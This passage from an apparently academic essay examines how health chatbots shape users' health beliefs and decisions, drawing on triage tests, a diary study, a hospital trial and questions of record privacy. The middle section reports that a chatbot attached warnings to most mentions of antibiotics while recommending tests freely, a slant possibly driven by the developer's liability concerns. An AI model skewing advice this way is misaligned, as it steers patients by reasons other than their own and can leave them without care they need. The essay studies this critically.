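A relative's opinion can reach the user through the model. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases in 16 variations. In borderline cases, the recommendation was much more likely to change when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide interval from 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. A user who then decides to stay at home seems to be following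 the model, although the reassurance began with her family. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures they find, so the size of the effect in ordinary chats is uncertain.

### Symptoms and doctors between sessions

People's beliefs about their health should change when their health changes. If a user rates "My headaches are nothing serious" at 70 on Monday and 30 on Thursday, the chatbot may have alarmed her, or she may have developed blurred vision on Wednesday. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes a diary study that collected some of the information needed to tell such cases apart. Patients supplied their chatbot transcripts, summarised what they had discussed with doctors and explained how the chatbot's advice differed from the doctors'. A detector that follows someone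 across sessions needs similar diary entries about new symptoms, test results and appointments.

Even with a perfect diary, a doctor's visit isn't always a separate cause, because having access to a chatbot beforehand can change what the doctor does. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised patients' access to a chatbot before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Comparing patients of the same doctors, they found that access lowered the share who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

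Some of the chatbot's influence therefore passed through the doctor. If a patient's view of antibiotics changes after a consultation, and a researcher subtracts that change as the doctor's effect, the researcher also removes part of the effect of the earlier chat. Comparing everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't avoids this mistake. That comparison also includes many people who never used the chatbot, since only 17% of those offered access did. Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 points among patients who used it.

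### Justified change that looks like undue influence

The same experiment shows that a shift can be hard to judge even after researchers have established its cause. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice.

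Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' fear of legal liability. Recommending a drug that harms someone is risky for the company, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines list protection from legal and reputational harm among their aims, but cautious medical writing in the training data could produce a similar slant. The experiment didn't vary the guidelines, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

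If the explanation is right, the advice meets part of Klenk's indifference criterion for manipulation, since something other than the patient's reasons shaped it. The resulting change may still be good. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, so a patient who comes to doubt them may have moved towards the evidence, though another may refuse a drug she needs. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about the overall effect on patients' welfare, because they can't tell how many of the missing prescriptions would have been appropriate.

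Telling those two patients apart requires a diagnosis, and sometimes knowing how the illness later progressed. Scoring whether the patient's belief became more accurate doesn't remove this difficulty, because the evidence supports "I should take this antibiotic" for some patients and not others.

### The sensitivity of health records

Researchers who want to trace a health belief to an action usually have to link a conversation to a medical record. Chen and colleagues matched chat logs to hospital data, and Hou and colleagues matched chatbot use to surveys and vaccination records. The linked records can reveal a patient's illness, what they feared about it and whether they ignored their doctor.

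Removing names may not be enough to make a transcript anonymous. Wardle and colleagues point out that a detailed personal story can identify its author, especially within a small community, and that the usual practice of publishing transcripts for other researchers increases this risk. The DebunkBot researchers redacted personal information, but redaction isn't yet standard. One alternative is tiered access, in which outsiders see more sensitive material only after further review.

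Some studies can use much less intrusive evidence. Wang and colleagues asked participants who reported a vaccination to send a photograph of the receipt with their personal details covered, and all 90 did so. Self-reports are even less intrusive. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on health and other personal matters after a 20-minute conversation. But users who want to seem sensible may exaggerate what they did as readily as what they believe, and there is no receipt to check when someone decides not to see a doctor.
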